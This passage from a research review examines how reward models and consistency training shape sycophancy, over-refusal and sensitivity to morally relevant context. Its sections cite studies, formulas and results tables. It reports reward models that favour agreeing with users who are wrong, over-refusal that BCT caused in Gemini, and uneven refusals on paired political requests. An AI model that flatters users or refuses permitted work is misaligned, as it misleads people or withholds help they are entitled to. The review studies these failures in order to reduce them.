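With β = 2, the agreement rate reaches 65%. If the model had originally agreed 1% of the time, the same optimization would raise the rate to only 7%, so a model that rarely makes a mistake is partly protected from a reward that favours that mistake.

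Real scores vary within each group, and agreement then increases exactly when the average of exp(β*r*) is higher for agreeing responses than for correcting ones. When optimization is weak, comparing the average scores is enough to tell whether agreement will increase. But raters can prefer agreement in most comparisons without giving it a higher average score. Suppose 95% of agreeing responses beat a correction 60% of the time, while the other 5% are so bad that they win once in 10,000 comparisons. Raters then prefer agreement in 57% of comparisons, but the Bradley–Terry formula gives it a slightly lower average score.

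Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia measured how often reward models favour agreement by instructing language models to write, for each prompt, 64 responses that endorsed a user's mistake and 64 that corrected it. Three open reward models scored the agreeing responses higher on average on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts. When the researchers sampled several responses from a separate model and kept the one with the highest score, sycophancy increased on those prompts and decreased on the others. The instructions may also have changed the responses' tone and length, which the researchers did not control for, so some of the measured preference may be for an encouraging style.

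They also derived the smallest correction that stops training from increasing sycophancy, which is to subtract a penalty λ from the score of agreeing responses. In the example above, λ is 1, which returns the rate of agreement to 20%. The penalty applies only when the user is wrong, so the developer must know which beliefs are false and detect agreement reliably. If it applied to every prompt, it would also discourage the model from confirming what users get right.

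Sycophancy also has sources other than biased rewards. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 versions of models from five families. Every base model already moved towards a claim in its prompt, and moved further when the claim came from a professor than when it came from an unreliable stranger. Three base models mostly kept their answers when a user replied "Are you sure? I don't think that's right," but the versions given further training abandoned theirs more often. This change was already present after supervised fine-tuning, and preference optimization then reduced it in one family and increased it in another.

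These results differ from those of Yang, Zehr and colleagues, described earlier, whose base models often gave in to pushback. Base models are not trained to hold conversations, and researchers test them in different ways, which may explain the disagreement. Neither study supports blaming preference training for all sycophancy, but the GPT-4o update suggests that such training can make sycophancy much worse.

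### Which kind of independence to require

Ideally, a developer would check a reward model by changing only the irrelevant attribute of a response, as in the definition of counterfactual invariance. This is hard for length, because cutting a 100-word answer to 50 words usually changes its content too. Veitch and colleagues therefore derived conditions that a developer can test on ordinary data. The right condition depends on whether the label causes the text or the text causes the label.

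Film reviews are an example of the label causing the text, since a reviewer's verdict determines what they write. Suppose a dataset has equal numbers of comedy and horror reviews, and 80% of the comedy reviews are positive, compared with 20% of the horror reviews. A classifier looks only at words of praise and identifies the verdict correctly 90% of the time in both genres. The table shows how often it predicts a positive verdict.

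| Reviews | Comedy | Horror |
|---|---|---|
| Truly positive | 90% | 90% |
| Truly negative | 10% | 10% |
| All | 74% | 26% |

This classifier ignores genre. Its predictions are independent of genre among reviews with the same verdict, but not overall, because the verdicts differ between genres. A penalty on the gap between 74% and 26% would push the classifier to score the same praise lower in a comedy review, or to give praise less weight in all reviews. The penalty could therefore create the dependence on genre that it was meant to remove.

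When the text causes the label, the right condition can be that predictions are independent of the irrelevant feature overall, rather than within each label. Suppose a model predicts how many "helpful" votes a product review will get and should ignore whether the review is positive. Book reviews may be more positive than clothing reviews, and book buyers may also vote more generously. An invariant prediction should then be independent of positivity across all reviews. It need not be independent among reviews with the same number of votes, because a clothing review probably had to be better written than a book review to get as many. If the link between positivity and votes comes instead from how the data was selected, and positivity adds no useful information, the prediction should be independent of positivity among reviews with the same number of votes.

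In an experiment with product reviews, Veitch and colleagues made small words such as "the" carry a misleading signal. The label caused the text in these data. Reversing the signal changed 1.4% of predictions after training with the penalty that matches this causal direction, compared with 2.8% for the best model trained with the mismatched penalty. In a second dataset of the same type, the mismatched penalty made models more sensitive to swapped adjectives.

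Even the correct test is weaker than counterfactual invariance, so passing it doesn't prove invariance. The theory also assumes that the part of the text unaffected by the irrelevant attribute is statistically independent of that attribute, and this often fails for agreement. Suppose users are right 70% of the time, and each question has two responses, one that agrees with the user and one that disagrees. Exactly one of the two is correct. A reward model that gives 1 point for a correct response and 0 for an incorrect one will give agreeing responses an average score of 0.7 and disagreeing responses an average of 0.3. Penalizing that gap would make the reward model less accurate.

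### Penalizing dependence on an attribute

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Reward Hacking*, built a causal reward model on this theory. They sort responses into groups by an attribute such as length and add a penalty to the usual training loss:

*L* = −log σ(*r*(chosen) − *r*(rejected)) + λ Σ MMD(scores in group *m*, scores in group *m′*).

The first term is averaged over the rated pairs, and the sum runs over pairs of groups. Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) measures how far apart two distributions are. The unconditional version compares all the responses in one group with all those in the other, while the conditional version compares chosen responses with chosen ones and rejected with rejected.

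For sycophancy, the researchers took questions with a suggested answer and added "Yes, you are right." to the chosen response 80% of the time and to the rejected one otherwise. They then used each reward model to train Llama-3 8B and sampled 50 responses to each test prompt. With an ordinary reward model, all 50 responses contained the phrase on 92.7% of prompts, compared with 62.6% with the unconditional penalty and 19.8% with the conditional one. The theory predicts this order because the researchers added the phrase according to which response was chosen, so the data resemble the film reviews and the conditional penalty fits them.

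But the test provides little evidence about whether the model agrees with users who are wrong, because the user in the published template suggests the correct answer, so "Yes, you are right" is true. The trained model may have learned only to leave out an accurate confirmation.

Wang and colleagues also tested whether the method could stop models from judging a review's sentiment by its topic. They altered three review datasets so that every positive review mentioned a particular topic, such as food. The table shows accuracy on reviews that didn't mention the topic, averaged over three topics per dataset.

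| Dataset | Ordinary reward model | Unconditional | Conditional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp (businesses) | 69% | 97% | 98% |
| IMDB (films) | 74% | 88% | 61% |
| Amazon (shoes) | 59% | 58% | 84% |

Each version failed to help on one dataset, and the conditional version clearly did harm on IMDB. The three datasets appear to have the same causal structure, so the theory doesn't explain the difference.

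*Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (2025) later tested the penalty on a small reward model and found smaller benefits. When the relationship between agreement and quality shifted, worst-case accuracy rose from 0.47 to 0.54. In a similar test with misleading topics, it rose only from 0.31 to 0.34, still below the 0.49 that random scores achieved in both tests.

Removing one bias can also strengthen another. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) argues that correcting for length alone can shift optimization towards sycophancy and expressed confidence. It also cites two length corrections that more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where raters had favoured the longer response. Some questions need a long answer, so a reward model that ignores length completely may miss part of what makes those answers good.

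### Training on edits that matter and edits that don't

Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, train for sensitivity and invariance together. Their method, Crome, adds two kinds of pairs to the human ratings:

1. A language model lists the qualities that matter for a question, such as accuracy and relevance. It then rewrites an answer to make one of them better or worse, and training rewards a higher score for the better version.
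2. The method places two answers under an unrelated question and labels them a tie.

For the question about Australia's capital, an edit might change "Canberra" to "Sydney" in a detailed answer, and the reward model should score the original higher. Under a question about boiling eggs, both answers are useless and should get the same score, even if one is longer or more polished. If Δ is the difference between the two scores, the loss for a tie is

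−½ [log σ(Δ) + log σ(−Δ)],

which is lowest when Δ = 0. The developer never has to name length or polish as a bias.

With these ties alone, a reward model could learn to ignore length only when both answers are irrelevant, and still favour longer answers to the original question. Srivastava and colleagues therefore also tried ties under the original question. In one version, a language model rewrote the worse answer to match the content of the better one while keeping the worse answer's style.

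They tested Crome on RewardBench, which measures how often a reward model picks the better of two answers. The table gives results for Gemma-2-9B trained to compare pairs of answers directly. RRM is an earlier method that also adds artificial comparisons to the training data.

| Method | Average | Difficult chat | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward model | 81.2% | 63.6% | 77.5% | 85.9% |
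| RRM | 82.5% | 71.1% | 74.7% | 87.3% |
| Crome | 87.8% | 72.3% | 87.1% | 94.4% |

With the Bradley–Terry formula, Crome's average lead over RRM on the same model fell to 2 points, and it did 3.3 points worse on difficult chat. On reWordBench, which changes the wording or format of the test items but not their meaning, Crome beat RRM on 21 of 23 kinds of change. But Crome's accuracy was still about 20% lower than on RewardBench, and RRM's was about 22% lower, so most of the sensitivity to irrelevant changes remained.

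Both kinds of pairs helped. Every version with ties did better than one trained only on changes in quality. Ties under unrelated questions gave the best average on RewardBench, while the style-preserving rewrites worked best on reWordBench. Crome still beat RRM by 2.6 points on RewardBench when a smaller open model, Gemma-3-27B, wrote the edits, so the benefit did not depend entirely on using a strong commercial model.

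Including both kinds of pairs prevents the reward model from giving everything the same score, but the method relies on the list of qualities being correct. If the language model lists "supports the user's view" as a quality, the edits will teach the reward model to favour sycophancy. Leaving out a quality can also do harm, especially with the style-preserving rewrites. If the list omits safety warnings and the better answer contains one that the rewrite leaves out, labelling the two a tie would train the reward model to treat the warning as a matter of style.

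Agreement is harder to change on its own than length. An editor can often shorten an answer without making it false, but if a user asks about Australia's capital, changing "Yes, it's Sydney" to "No, it's Canberra" changes both whether the response agrees with the user and whether it is correct. It would be cleaner to keep the responses fixed and change the user's opinion in the prompt. A response that says only "Canberra" should outscore one that says only "Sydney" by about the same amount whether the user suggests Sydney, suggests Perth or makes no suggestion. This works because the user's opinion doesn't affect which city is the capital, but other details in a prompt can properly change which response is better.

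## Context that should change the answer on moral grounds

A user's age, distress or profession can change what a model should tell them, even when the facts they ask about stay the same. The earlier example of someone who asks about painkillers and mentions self-harm is one such case. A model that has learned to ignore whatever users add to a question could ignore these details too.

### Four prompts about one decision

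Suppose a user is keeping a friend's car keys and asks whether to return them when the friend asks for them back. Normally the answer is yes. It becomes no if the user adds that the friend is drunk and about to drive home, but it should stay the same if the user adds that the keys are on a red ring. Including or omitting each addition gives four prompts, and the correct answer is no for the two that say the friend is drunk and about to drive, and yes for the other two.

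| | Ring not mentioned | Keys are on a red ring |
|---|---|---|
| Drinking not mentioned | Yes | Yes |
| Friend is drunk and about to drive | No | No |

A model can fail by changing its verdict too readily or not readily enough, so the test needs two scores. Stability is how often the verdict stays the same when only the ring changes. Responsiveness is how often the verdict changes when only the drinking changes. The table gives the model's verdicts for the plain, ring, drunk, and combined versions, in that order.

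| Model | Verdicts | Stability | Responsiveness | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always says yes | Yes, yes, yes, yes | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| Reverses with every edit | Yes, no, no, yes | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| Says no if the user adds anything | Yes, no, no, no | 50% | 50% | 75% |
| Gets everything backwards | No, no, yes, yes | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Judges correctly | Yes, yes, no, no | 100% | 100% | 100% |

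A test that varied only the ring would give a perfect score to the model that always says yes. Accuracy alone can't distinguish that model from the one that reverses its verdict with every edit, although their faults are opposite. Of the four faulty models, the one that says no to any addition is right most often, and its caution resembles the over-refusal that BCT caused in Gemini. The backwards model shows why the test must check whether the verdicts are correct as well as how they change.

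Consistency training can help or harm with the same four prompts. If the clean and cued prompts differ only in the ring, BCT teaches the model to ignore the ring. But if a program automatically adds background details to requests, and one of them is that the friend is drunk, the training target is still the answer to the clean prompt, so BCT trains the model to recommend giving car keys to a drunk friend.

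### Image classifiers that ignored too much

Researchers found a similar problem in image classifiers several years earlier. In *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018) looked for large changes to an image that left the classifier's output the same, while most research on fooling classifiers focused on tiny changes that altered it.

Researchers built a network that can run backwards. Its final layer keeps all the information in the image, but only 1,000 of its numbers, one for each class, determine the classification. They took those 1,000 numbers from one photograph and the remaining numbers from another, then ran the network in reverse. The resulting image looked like the second photograph, but the network gave it exactly the same class probabilities as the first. A standard network had nearly the same weakness.

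They trace this partly to the usual training loss, which rewards a network for predicting the label. Once a few features are enough for that, using the others doesn't lower the loss further. To fix this, they add a second classifier trained to predict the label from the unused numbers, and they train the network so that those numbers contain nothing useful for the prediction.

Training for robustness can make the problem worse. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) studies classifiers that learn to keep their answer under any change smaller than some limit ε. The smallest change that turns an image into a different digit has size ε*. If ε is larger than ε*, the classifier learns to ignore some changes that matter, and if ε is smaller, it may still react to larger changes that don't matter. For example,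 changing 20 pixels can turn a 3 into a 5, while moving the whole 3 slightly to one side usually changes many more, so no single limit on the number of changed pixels handles both cases correctly.

One model came with a proof that it would classify at least 87% of test digits correctly even if every pixel's brightness changed by up to 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. Tramèr and colleagues edited 50 digits by hand within that limit to make them look like other digits. The model agreed with human judges on only 12% of the edited digits. The proof was valid, but it assumed that changes within the limit never alter the correct answer.

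In another test, the researchers changed a few pixels in each image and kept the images that people then read as a different digit. An ordinary network gave the same label as people on 80% of these, while five robust networks did so on 27% to 58%. The robust networks still did well on standard test images because those images are unusually uniform. For instance, the number of bright pixels helps identify an 8 in that dataset, but it would be a poor guide to handwriting in general.

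Training on small, harmless rotations and shifts made robust models agree with people more often. But models trained to withstand large brightness changes still did worse than an ordinary network. Tramèr and colleagues also proved that finding a distance measure that always places images of the same class closer together than images of different classes is as hard as solving the classification task.

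In text, too, a developer can't infer from the size of an edit whether a model should ignore it. Adding the three words "She is drunk" to a prompt reverses the right answer, while a hundred-word story about a holiday may not affect it.

### Equal treatment where law or fact calls for a difference

People often test a model for prejudice by replacing one social group with another in a prompt and treating a change in the output as a sign of bias. In *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025) reviewed 37 fairness benchmarks for language models and found that 32 were based on the assumption that a fair model should treat all groups alike.

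Sometimes that assumption is wrong. A US employer that bans headwear may have to make an exception for a hijab but not for a baseball cap. A synagogue may be able to consider religion when it hires an executive director, while most employers may not. Wang and colleagues wrote eight sets of 2,000 multiple-choice questions. In half of each set, the correct answer distinguishes between groups, and in the other half it treats them alike. They used two scores:

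difference awareness = correct distinctions / all questions that call for one

contextual awareness = correct distinctions / (correct distinctions + distinctions made where none is called for)

A model that always treats groups alike has a difference awareness of 0. A model that always picks a group, and picks the right group whenever there is one, has a difference awareness of 1 but a contextual awareness of only 1,000 / 2,000 = 0.5.

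GPT-4o and Gemma-2 9B scored between 0.95 and 1 on two established fairness benchmarks, but they rarely exceeded 0.75 on either new score. Among ten models from 2024, the more capable ones had better contextual awareness but no better difference awareness. Instructions to avoid bias nearly always lowered difference awareness. Some models correctly answered that women were over-represented in an occupation, but said that neither sex was when the prompt told them to be fair. Prompts that encouraged models to notice differences could not simply replace these instructions, because they led models to draw distinctions where they shouldn't.

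Half of these question sets have reasonably objective answers because they concern facts or law, while the other half depend on values that some people reject. One set, for example, is based on the view that under-represented groups deserve extra effort in recruitment, so a person who opposes affirmative action would mark the answers differently. Wang and colleagues therefore advise users to choose the sets that suit their purpose instead of averaging all eight.

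These experiments used prompts rather than training, so they don't show what fine-tuning on swapped group names would do. But fine-tuning may carry a similar risk, because if every training pair has the same target answer for both groups, the data contain no examples of when the answers should differ.

### Noticing what matters morally

A model must recognize that a detail matters before that detail can properly change its verdict. In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025) asked members of the public to compare moral analyses by six models with analyses by other people. On 12 cases from earlier research, all six models identified the morally important features at least as well as people did. The researchers then prepared 12 new cases with less loaded language and more irrelevant detail, and three of the models did worse than people on these.

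The largest gap, for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, means that judges would prefer the human answer about 59% of the time. The human answers were also the best of several for each case, so they set a higher standard than a typical person's answer would. Because the two experiments used different cases, the irrelevant details may not account for the whole decline.

Newer models appear to give more stable answers. In *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs*, Kilov, Guyot and colleagues (2026) generated 1,000 short cases and added emotional anecdotes, irrelevant details or unrelated chat histories. They chose the anecdotes and details because earlier work suggested that such material can sway models. Stability would mean little if the additions, like the red key ring, were unlikely to affect any model's answers.

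Eight models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, listed the morally relevant features of each case with and without the additions. A program measured how similar the lists were in meaning. The average similarity was 0.80 to 0.86, compared with 0.57 to 0.69 for lists from unrelated cases. The additions often changed how many features a model listed, but apparently not their general content.

An average can still hide a serious omission. Suppose a model lists ten features of a case, and after an irrelevant addition nine of them have matches with a similarity of 0.85. The tenth, that the friend is drunk, is missing, and its closest match scores 0.6. The average is

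(9 × 0.85 + 0.6) / 10 = 0.825,

which falls within the range the eight models achieved. The 2026 study also acknowledges that a model giving the same generic list for every case would appear perfectly stable.

Other evidence suggests that leading models can identify morally relevant considerations. *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (2026) reports that models' marking guides for moral cases included 83% to 89% of the considerations in guides written by people. But being able to list considerations on request doesn't show that a model will act on them. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) describes a related concern, raised by Haas and colleagues in *Nature*, that a model may imitate moral reasoning without stable commitments.

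In *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, Sauter and Schirmer (2026) gave 22 models dilemmas about whether to break a moral rule, for example by killing a gang leader to save hostages. They changed each dilemma by stating the benefit explicitly, describing the victims' suffering vividly, or replacing strangers with the user's family. Most of these changes made the models about 5 to 15 percentage points more likely to choose to break the rule.

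A survey of 132 people found shifts of similar size, but people responded most to family ties (12 points) and least to the stated benefit (8 points), whereas most models responded most to the stated benefit. Models that agreed with people on the original dilemmas didn't necessarily respond to context as people did.

It is also unclear whether they should. Someone who thinks morality requires strict impartiality would call favouring one's own family a mistake, while many parents would call it a duty. Sauter and Schirmer leave the question open, but suggest that a legal system may need less of this sensitivity and a personal assistant may need more.

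They also showed that a developer can remove the effect of the context. In Llama-3.1-8B, they calculated the average difference between the activations with and without each kind of context, then subtracted it while the model was answering. A strong enough subtraction eliminated the effect and even reversed it, but lowered scores on general tests by 1 to 3 points. ACT also reduces differences between activations, though by training, so this result suggests that ACT could suppress a response to moral context if the training pairs included such context.

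### Advice that is safe for most people

A user asks for a plan to fast two days a week and adds that they take insulin. The plan may be reasonable for most healthy adults, but fasting on insulin can cause dangerously low blood sugar. "I take insulin" has much the same form as "I think the answer is B", because both are short remarks about the user, and deleting either from the prompt would leave the request unchanged.

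*Safe for Whom?* (2025) rates advice on a seven-point scale, both for a generic user and for a person with a known profile. In its two published case studies, advice that scored 5 for the generic user scored only 2 or 3 for the person with the profile. These cases were chosen to illustrate the problem, so they don't show how often it occurs. *HelpBench* (2026), which tests advice on privacy, safety and security, found potentially problematic or harmful advice in one in ten responses from current models, often because the advice didn't account for the context.

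A developer can't just tell a model to use or ignore all personal details, because their relevance depends on the question. Epistemic independence training treats a liking for Italian food as a distraction, which is correct for most questions, but that detail is very useful when the user asks where to eat.

As a precaution, a developer can treat such details like evidence, keeping them in both prompts of a training pair and varying only the user's unsupported opinion. This works only if the model already responds well to those details. If it doesn't, the developer could reverse the pair, as Han and colleagues did for the choking risk of whole tomatoes.

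Users also leave out important details. *HelpBench* suggests further research on when a model should ask for missing context before giving advice. A model trained to copy immediate answers may learn not to ask for that context.

### Left and right as mirror images

Politics adds another difficulty, because people disagree about which requests are equivalent. Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, assembled 50 pairs of left-coded and right-coded subjects, such as Barack Obama and Ronald Reagan. They prompted a model to describe or argue how good, bad, right or wrong each subject is. In one example, GPT-5.5 gave a long critique of Christianity but declined to make a blanket attack on Islam.

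Sentiment Consistency measures how evenly a model's tone and framing treat the two sides, and Helpfulness Consistency measures how directly and fully it responds. A model that hedges every answer can do well on tone while being unhelpful. It can also be helpful but slant every answer if it enthusiastically argues for whatever the user requests.

The training method scores each response by itself. For prompts about tone, a judge model compares the response with one left-leaning and one right-leaning sample on the same topic. The reward is

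*r* = balance × helpfulness,

where balance is highest midway between the samples. A bland refusal earns nothing, however balanced it is. Other prompts reward helpfulness alone. Phan and colleagues used about 1,000 prompts to train Qwen3-14B, and a different judge produced these results.

| Model | Sentiment Consistency | Helpfulness Consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, untrained | 20.9% | 51.6% |
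| Qwen3-14B, trained | 61.5% | 95.1% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 47.4% | 87.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 38.0% | 76.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 39.3% | 64.3% |

Despite its name, Helpfulness Consistency averages separate scores. A model that fully helped the left and never helped the right would score 50%, the same as one that half helped both sides. A public set of paired requests with different wording, which gives credit for helping both sides or declining both, provides stronger evidence. The trained model scored 98% on it, up from 82%.

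The list of pairs is the weakest part of the method. One pair matches systemic racism with rugged individualism, so the prompts include requests to explain how good each one is. People on the left who talk about systemic racism consider it an evil, so praising it is not the left-wing counterpart of praising rugged individualism. A model that treats these requests differently may have a good reason, but the benchmark would count the difference against it. Other pairs match Planned Parenthood with the National Rifle Association, and empathy with logic, and whether these are comparable is partly a political question.

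Phan and colleagues' approach also conflicts in principle with part of Wang and colleagues' benchmark. The benchmark treats assuming that a Muslim is a terrorist as more harmful than assuming the same of an atheist, because the assumption about the Muslim matches an existing stereotype. Phan and colleagues list giving disproportionate attention to harms against particular groups as a form of bias. Someone who accepts the benchmark's principle may want a model to be more careful when criticizing some groups than others, which Phan and colleagues' approach is meant to discourage.

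Balance can also misrepresent the evidence. *The Table of Media Bias Elements* (2026) explains that presenting both sides works for opinions but misleads when one side is wrong about a verifiable fact. Phan and colleagues list this false balance among 38 manipulation techniques, and say their method targets only the contested gap between the two sides. But if one sample answer stated an established finding and the other cast doubt on it, the midpoint between them would be false balance. They acknowledge that a trained model would inherit any imbalance in the samples, which a language model wrote.

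The training also changed the model's policy preferences, not just its tone. On a scale where Joe Biden is at −9.4 and Mitt Romney at +9.5, the model moved from −8.1 to −5.0. Phan and colleagues describe this as more centrist, but note that the midpoint on an issue is not necessarily the consensus.

Other researchers define neutrality differently. *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (2026) defines it as the highest approval that both sides give equally, on the grounds that neutrality exists to maintain trust. Two responses with matching tone could fail this test if one side's supporters found both unfair. *NewsBench* (2026) first classifies the prompt, since a request to argue one side calls for a different response from an open question. *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (2025) argues that every response, including silence, takes a position, so developers can only approximate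 neutrality. A developer has to choose among these definitions before deciding which differences to train away.

### Whether anyone can list the irrelevant features

All these methods require someone to decide which changes shouldn't matter. Some moral philosophers doubt that anyone can make that decision with a general rule. They are called particularists, and Jonathan Dancy is the best known of them.

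In one of Dancy's examples, you borrow a book from a friend and then learn that the friend stole it from a library. Borrowing something normally gives you a reason to return it to the lender. Dancy argues that here it gives you no reason at all, rather than a reason outweighed by something more important. If you break a promise to meet someone because you stopped to save a life, you still owe them an apology. You don't owe your friend an apology for returning the book to the library.

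The argument from such cases runs as follows:

1. A feature that favours an action in one case may count for nothing, or even count against it, in another.
2. A moral principle would have to give the feature the same role in every case.
3. Sound moral judgement therefore can't depend on a set of such principles.

W. D. Ross, an earlier philosopher, accepted part of this. He thought principles could state which considerations carry weight, such as having made a promise, but not what a person should do overall (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism*). Dancy doubts even the principles about which considerations carry weight. A more cautious version of particularism allows that some principles may be true but denies that good moral judgement needs them (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Moral Particularism*).

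Generalists, who defend principles, usually dispute the second step. A principle can include its own exceptions, such as "return what you borrow, unless the lender had no right to it." The qualified principle can apply the same way everywhere, even though having borrowed something is not always a reason to return it. Particularists reply that the list of exceptions may never end. Generalists can answer that people learn morality from a limited number of cases and still judge new ones, which would be hard to explain if nothing general guided them. Cullity and Holton's *Particularism and Moral Theory* sets out a middle position, in which some considerations count for an action in one context and against it in another, while others always count the same way.

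The red key ring has no bearing on whether to return the keys, unless the user has also said that the friend's own keys are on a blue ring. In that case, the red ring suggests that these keys belong to someone else. A particularist can say that a supposedly irrelevant feature has become important, while a generalist can answer that ownership mattered all along and the ring is only evidence of it. On either view, a model trained to ignore a fixed list of details, including the ring's color, would give the wrong answer here.

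Training doesn't require such a list, however. Let *I*(*x*) be the set of edits that are irrelevant to a particular prompt *x*. The model should satisfy

*f*(*g*(*x*)) = *f*(*x*) for every edit *g* in *I*(*x*).

The set can differ from prompt to prompt, and describing it completely for every prompt might be as hard as answering the moral questions themselves. Tramèr and colleagues found a similar difficulty with distances between images. But a developer needs only enough correct examples from the set, and people can often agree about individual edits. In the 2026 study of moral sensitivity, two experts checked 30 of the altered cases and agreed almost completely that the added details were irrelevant.

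### What consistency training does to moral context

No published study appears to have given consistency-trained models a test like the four-prompt one. The closest results each cover only part of it. When Gautam and colleagues used BCT to stop a model from adopting a dictator's identity, it also stopped adopting admirable ones. This is evidence that the model became less sensitive to context, but not that its moral judgement got worse.

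Phan and colleagues tested how their political training affected the value a model implicitly places on different people's lives. The model's valuations of other racial groups differed from its valuation of white people by an average factor of about 38 before training and about 3.3 afterwards. Race should make no difference here, so this is a clear improvement in stability. The test doesn't measure responsiveness, because it contains no case in which a fact about a person should change the decision.

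Judging by its objective, BCT should teach a model to ignore morally relevant text if the text added to training prompts includes it, which is the main reason to expect harm. It is less certain that training on added opinions alone would make a model ignore "I take insulin." Consistency training reduced the influence of right hints as well as wrong ones, and training against pressure sometimes made models less responsive to evidence, so some loss of sensitivity to morally relevant context seems possible. But BCT often failed to transfer even to the same hint in a different position, which suggests that its effects may not spread that far.

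A direct test would be fairly easy to run. Researchers could give the four prompts to a model before and after consistency training, and to a control model given the same amount of ordinary fine-tuning. With one relevant pair from each of 500 dilemmas, a fall in responsiveness from 90% to 80% would have a 95% margin of error of about 4.4 percentage points, so the test could detect it.
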